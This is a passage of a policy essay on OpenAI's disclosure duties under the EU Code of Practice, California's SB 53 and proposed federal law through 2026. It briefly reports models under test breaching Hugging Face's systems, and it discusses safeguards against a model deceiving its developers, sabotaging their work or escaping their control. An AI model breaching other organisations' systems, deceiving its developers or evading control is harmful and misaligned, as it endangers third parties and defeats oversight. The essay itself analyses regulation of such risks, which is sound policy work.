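The Code entitles the public to much less information than regulators. Developers must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and can skip it for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The essay by nomadsvagabonds was right that the Code does not guarantee public disclosure. But developers must give regulators the Model Report without being asked, so nomadsvagabonds understated what regulators get in writing that the transparency provisions mostly give regulators and customers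 information on request.

| | EU Code of Practice | CAISI agreement | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the developer provides** | A detailed Model Report | Access for national security tests | A safety framework and a transparency report for each new frontier model |
| **Who sees it** | The AI Office; the public sometimes gets a summary | CAISI and the developer, unless they publish results | Anyone |
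| **Who enforces it** | The European Commission, under the AI Act | Nobody | California's attorney general |

Lehane was therefore right that the Code and the California bill overlapped, and the Code required a more detailed report. But if California had accepted his proposal, its residents could have lost the public report, the main thing SB 53 offered them. European officials would have had a detailed account of a model's risks, but Californians would have had to rely on whatever OpenAI chose to publish.

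### SB 53 as enacted

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and most of it took effect on January 1, 2026. In the bill's findings, reproduced in the law archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. It concluded that reporting had to be mandatory because not every developer's reporting was consistent and sufficient.

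SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer only has to give basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can meet these requirements by publishing the information in a system card, which OpenAI had treated as optional for GPT-4.1.

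The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Its casualty threshold is much lower than the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of casualties. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. But the law does not require a transparency report to cover hate speech, harassment or most of the other everyday misuse covered in a system card.

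Large developers also choose their own risk thresholds and tests. They must publish these in a framework, which the law then requires them to follow. They may redact trade secrets and security details but must explain each redaction.

Some of the other reports the law requires are confidential. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law protects whistleblowers and prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation.

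According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by removing the bill's requirement for independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee's summary names several industry groups that opposed the bill or wanted it amended, and lists Anthropic as a supporter. It does not mention OpenAI, so there is no good basis for attributing the changes to Lehane's letter.

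SB 53 largely matches OpenAI's request about small developers. Those below the computing threshold have no reporting duties under the law, and those above it that earn less than $500 million have lighter duties and do not face the law's civil penalties.

OpenAI got very little of what it wanted on deemed compliance. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. California will then treat a developer that chooses to follow the federal standard as compliant on incident reporting, but the developer violates California law if it fails to meet that standard. Lehane had asked for credit for signing an agreement, but this clause covers only incident reporting and requires developers to meet a standard.

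Signing the EU Code does not exempt a developer from any part of SB 53. A CAISI agreement wouldn't either, because it is not a law, regulation or guidance document. SB 53 also has a clause under which it does not apply where federal law preempts it, but federal law would preempt it even without that clause.

### GPT-4.1 under three tests

OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4.1, so nobody outside the company can be certain how the two laws would classify it. OpenAI's own test, a comparison with its other models, is easier to apply, and GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model by that test.

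If SB 53 had been in force on April 14, 2025, OpenAI would have had to publish a transparency report for GPT-4.1 that day, provided the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, because offering a model to developers through an API counts as deployment. The comparison with o3 would not have removed that duty, but it might have made the report short. The law requires summaries of the assessments that a developer carries out under its own framework, and OpenAI could have argued that its framework did not call for a full assessment of a weaker model.

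If GPT-4.1 took 10^26 operations or fewer, the law would have required nothing of OpenAI, however capable the model was. The total includes the operations used to train any earlier model that OpenAI developed further to make GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 mini and nano would each have needed a separate count. Even above the threshold, the law would not have required OpenAI to publish the refusal and jailbreak results that were missing at launch.

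The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. By default, the AI Act treats a model trained with more than that as posing systemic risk, though regulators can also consider other criteria. If GPT-4.1 exceeded that figure, it would presumably fall under the stricter EU rules, but not right away. The rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market, such as GPT-4.1, enforcement begins only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

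If OpenAI released an identical model today and its training exceeded 10^25 operations, the company would have to send the AI Office a Model Report under the Code. It might still avoid publishing a summary by showing that the model was "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. Heidecke made a similar argument about o3, but here OpenAI would have to justify it in writing to a regulator. If the training used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, SB 53 would not require a report.

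## Disclosure under law and OpenAI's changed position in 2026

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, soon accused OpenAI of breaking the law, drawing much of its evidence from the card.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the first model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but applied the rating as a precaution because it was the first model to pass the thresholds on all of OpenAI's three hacking tests. In one test, which involved attacks on simulated networks, the model completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. However, it solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage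 attacks, which was run by the security lab Irregular.

The dispute is about one row of a table in the Preparedness Framework. The row lists what OpenAI requires for a model that is High in cybersecurity, including safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These protect against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, rather than against people misusing it. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

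OpenAI wrote in the card that its wording was "ambiguous". It had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

The framework gives this reading some support, because the same row describes a risk from such models "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But that phrase is in the description of the risk, and the list of required safeguards has no such condition. A separate table also calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model combines long-range autonomy with any High capability, so on OpenAI's reading the line in the cybersecurity row adds almost nothing to that requirement.

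Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article setting out the Midas Project's case. The critics seem to have the better reading, but the text was perhaps less clear than they suggested. In April 2025, the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had concluded only that a High rating would "probably" trigger the safeguards.

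Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to judge whether the model had long-range autonomy, and it acknowledged in the card that it had no robust test for this. It relied on proxies and on the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. Some other evidence in the card points toward long-range autonomy. CAISI, the federal testing body, saw the model continue to make progress on hard hacking tasks over tens of hours. OpenAI was also monitoring the model's internal use, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal deployment risks. If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that it had met the requirement anyway.

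### What SB 53 changed

Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework was breaking a promise. SB 53 then required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a disagreement about one row of a table was also about whether OpenAI had violated state law. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little: a developer can adopt a plan of its choice and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. OpenAI explained in the system card what the framework's wording was intended to mean and promised to make this more explicit in a future version, although it could have clarified the wording before releasing the model.

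Making these documents binding also gives companies a reason to promise less. Gallagher reports that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its more detailed safety policy outside the law's scope. Gallagher also doubts that a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would deter OpenAI, which is valued at $730 billion. The fine alone seems unlikely to deter it, but a finding that OpenAI had broken the first state law of this kind would also damage its standing with the lawmakers it was lobbying.

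The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI, but it concerned a July security breach at the AI company Hugging Face, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. In a July article by Nolan about the breach, Johnston had returned to the February dispute, arguing that OpenAI now clearly had a model with long-range autonomy and asking where the safeguards were.

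### Reverse federalism

In 2025 OpenAI tried to keep states from making their own rules on frontier safety. By spring 2026 it was asking them to pass such rules, as long as the laws matched. Chris Lehane called this approach "reverse federalism." Large states would copy one another until they had created a national standard in practice, which Congress could later write into federal law.

Lehane explained the reasoning in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, an interview from before Illinois's legislative session ended in May. He would have preferred a federal law, but Congress was deadlocked, and he thought states like California would regulate AI whatever the industry wanted, so the only open question was what kind of rules they would pass. He modeled the plan on the technology industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws, which many privacy advocates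 regarded as giveaways because they did not let people sue over violations.

In addition to SB 53, OpenAI now backed New York's RAISE Act, which has similar transparency and reporting requirements, and Illinois's SB 315, which adds mandatory audits by outside firms. Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had worked to weaken SB 53 and had watered down the New York law by pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to align it with California's. If so, aligning the laws brought New York's stricter requirements down to California's level. A spokesperson for Newsom denied that a single company had engineered California's AI policy.

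OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill is harder to fit into this account. Calvin had expected the company to push for a version without audits, and was pleasantly surprised when it endorsed the bill with them. He said its earlier lobbying had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard", whereas its approach in Illinois looked like "a deliberate reset". OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin over his work on SB 53, so his praise counts for more than most. The endorsement also committed OpenAI to an outside check on whether it follows its own framework, which SB 53 does not require.

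### The June blueprint

On June 2, OpenAI set out the federal law it wanted in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Developers would have to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions for security and trade secrets. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year, and companies that failed to comply would face enforceable consequences.

This was a large change from March 2025, when OpenAI had offered voluntary cooperation in return for preemption and protection from liability. The blueprint would make disclosure mandatory and rejects "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility for severe harms, but it doesn't specify which models would need a transparency report. OpenAI wanted Congress to build on the state laws, including SB 53, which has a computing threshold. Congress could choose another test, and its choice would determine whether a model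 like GPT-4.1 needed a report.

The most capable models would also have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

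One argument for this limit is that a power to block releases would amount to a licensing system. The policy writer Dean Ball thought the proposal reasonable partly because testing by a civilian agency, mostly without classified information, would avoid such a system. Anthropic took the opposite view eight days later and proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests. Under OpenAI's plan, a company could legally release a model against CAISI's advice, but it would have to do so publicly. That requirement is a deterrent only if CAISI finishes its work on time.

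Under the last part of the bargain, Congress would preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" once the federal framework was in place. States could still legislate on other subjects, such as the protection of young people and data centers' use of electricity. OpenAI's policy agenda, published the next day, repeated the request in almost the same words. OpenAI had kept the narrow scope of its 2025 request but was now offering federal duties in exchange. By contrast, Gallagher points out that the White House's legislative recommendations of March 20 called for preempting state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

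### Would preemption come too early?

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a detailed markup of the blueprint, warning that Congress could preempt state laws before the federal system could work. Preemption can take effect as soon as Congress passes a bill, but the audits, evaluations and comparable reports depend on methods, definitions and qualified assessors that mostly don't exist yet.

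The blueprint partly answers this objection. OpenAI wanted CAISI to take on new duties gradually, with the money and people to carry them out, and it supported preemption only with a "comprehensive federal framework in place". But "in place" could mean when the president signs the framework into law or when CAISI is evaluating models, which might be years later. A bill could remove the ambiguity by keeping state laws in force until the federal audits and evaluations begin, but OpenAI did not propose this condition.

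The institute also questioned the plan to create a private industry of assessors from scratch. It suggested that, with only about five frontier developers to assess, the government might be able to do the work faster and more independently. It noted that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", although several duties depend on the term.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, was much more favorable. He called it "a highly reasonable document" that exceeded his expectations and thought that, with good details, it could be the minimum deal worth considering. He worried mostly about what would happen to it in Washington. He thought fines of a million dollars would be far too small, and that a federal government might enforce the law selectively or not at all. Congress could also dilute state laws that he already considered weak. If it then preempted all state law on frontier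 risk and never returned to the subject, the country would have given up a great deal for modest transparency. He preferred to preempt only state provisions that duplicated federal ones.

According to Mowshowitz, Calvin also liked much of the blueprint but was extremely wary of preemption. Both worried about giving up the states' power to improve on a national standard, though neither objected to the standard itself. California's record supports their concern, since SB 53 became law while Congress was still arguing about whether states should be able to act at all.

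### The August and September requests

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for attempts to get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, and would have to protect their own systems throughout development. Reporters linked the request to the July incident in which two models OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face's systems. California's rules had not required OpenAI to disclose the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI described its support for SB 53 as part of its efforts to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

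The request went beyond the June blueprint, which had called for incident reports only on "deployed models". It also addressed a limit of system cards, which are published with the finished model, too late to warn anyone about what it did during testing. In September, Lehane added that developers should have to notify affected organizations promptly in writing, which would help the victims but would not by itself give the public a report.

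Calvin welcomed the August request. He wrote that the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to many policymakers, and that it helped to hear this from OpenAI. He was less impressed by OpenAI's term reverse federalism, which he wrote "seems kinda like normal federalism to me". He also found the company's statement about supporting SB 53 "a little funny", given how it had behaved while the legislature was considering the bill.

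The record supports him. The Next Web reports that OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it, and Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the company had lobbied against it. On September 9, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. This was true of the previous year but left out the period when support could have helped the bill pass. In the same post, Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI was now backing some bills it had previously declined to endorse, and attributed this to a recent jump in AI capabilities. He was referring to four new California bills and did not apply this explanation to SB 53.

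The September post was also OpenAI's strongest call for federal law. Lehane asked for mandatory national regulation based on models' capabilities and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. The four California bills had passed the legislature and were on their way to Newsom. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors. Both could make it easier to check what developers disclose. SB 1119 covered children's use of companion chatbots, and AB 1864 covered the screening of orders for synthetic genes.

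The endorsement of SB 813 was a change of emphasis. Two months earlier, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) had warned states against "policy creep" and argued that they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. In September he still preferred federal standards for assessors, but he thought California could start without them and wrote that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place."

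### Rivals and the super PAC

Stricter rules could also help OpenAI by burdening its competitors. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Fortune that monitoring models throughout development would require staff and technology that smaller companies might struggle to afford. He thought this could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers, but added that the protections might still be necessary.

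Lehane answered in September that frontier rules should apply only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable models, and not to startups or researchers far from the frontier. This is a good answer if the final law has such a limit. An amendment that kept SB 53's revenue threshold would exempt most of the companies Kimura had in mind. But a company just above the threshold would have to meet the same requirements as OpenAI with far less money.

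OpenAI's critics also point to the political spending of its president, Greg Brockman, who helps fund Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates). Politico reported that the network had spent well over $1 million trying to defeat the RAISE Act's lead sponsor in a House race. The Next Web reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) that super PACs backed by Brockman and the investment firm a16z were spending heavily for a national framework that would override state rules.

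The two positions are less contradictory than they appear, because Brockman's donations are not OpenAI's and the company openly supports preemption once a federal framework exists. Stan argues that they fit together, because in both cases the industry tries to control who writes the rules. The spending against the RAISE Act's sponsor is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's support for the act. A legislator considering a similar bill would have reason to give more weight to the super PAC than to OpenAI's endorsement. Mowshowitz's approval of the blueprint depended partly on whether the PACs would adopt the same position.

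### Where the proposals stood by December 2026

OpenAI made its August request in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico doubted that the changes could pass in time. Lehane's September list of bills awaiting Newsom's signature included no amendment to SB 53, which suggests that the changes did not pass. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), so California may still add requirements through regulation.

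Newsom signed at least one of the four bills that OpenAI endorsed. His office announced in *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) that he signed AB 1864, the gene-synthesis bill, on September 30. The bill is a useful safeguard against biological weapons, but it does not require AI developers to disclose anything.

In Congress, the proposal closest to OpenAI's was a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, which appeared two days after the blueprint. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). OpenAI had proposed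 annual audits.

The time limit improves on the blueprint for anyone who fears that Congress would preempt state laws and then neglect the subject. But laws on "AI development" could cover more than laws on frontier safety risks, depending on the definition. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), labor unions and consumer advocates objected to the draft, House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Lehane called the representatives' work "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions were worthy of support, but he did not commit OpenAI to the whole draft.

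Preemption was still in dispute at the end of November. The privacy group EPIC had contested every federal move toward it since December 2025. EPIC maintained that no president or agency could erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Its argument is about the executive branch, while OpenAI's proposal relies on Congress, which can override state law.

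OpenAI stated its position on preemption most clearly in its June 3 policy agenda, where it supported preempting state laws on the same frontier safety risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Lehane's September post does not mention preemption. He wrote that Congress could eventually "codify" the standard states were building, which is compatible with the June position but leaves open whether states could then go further.
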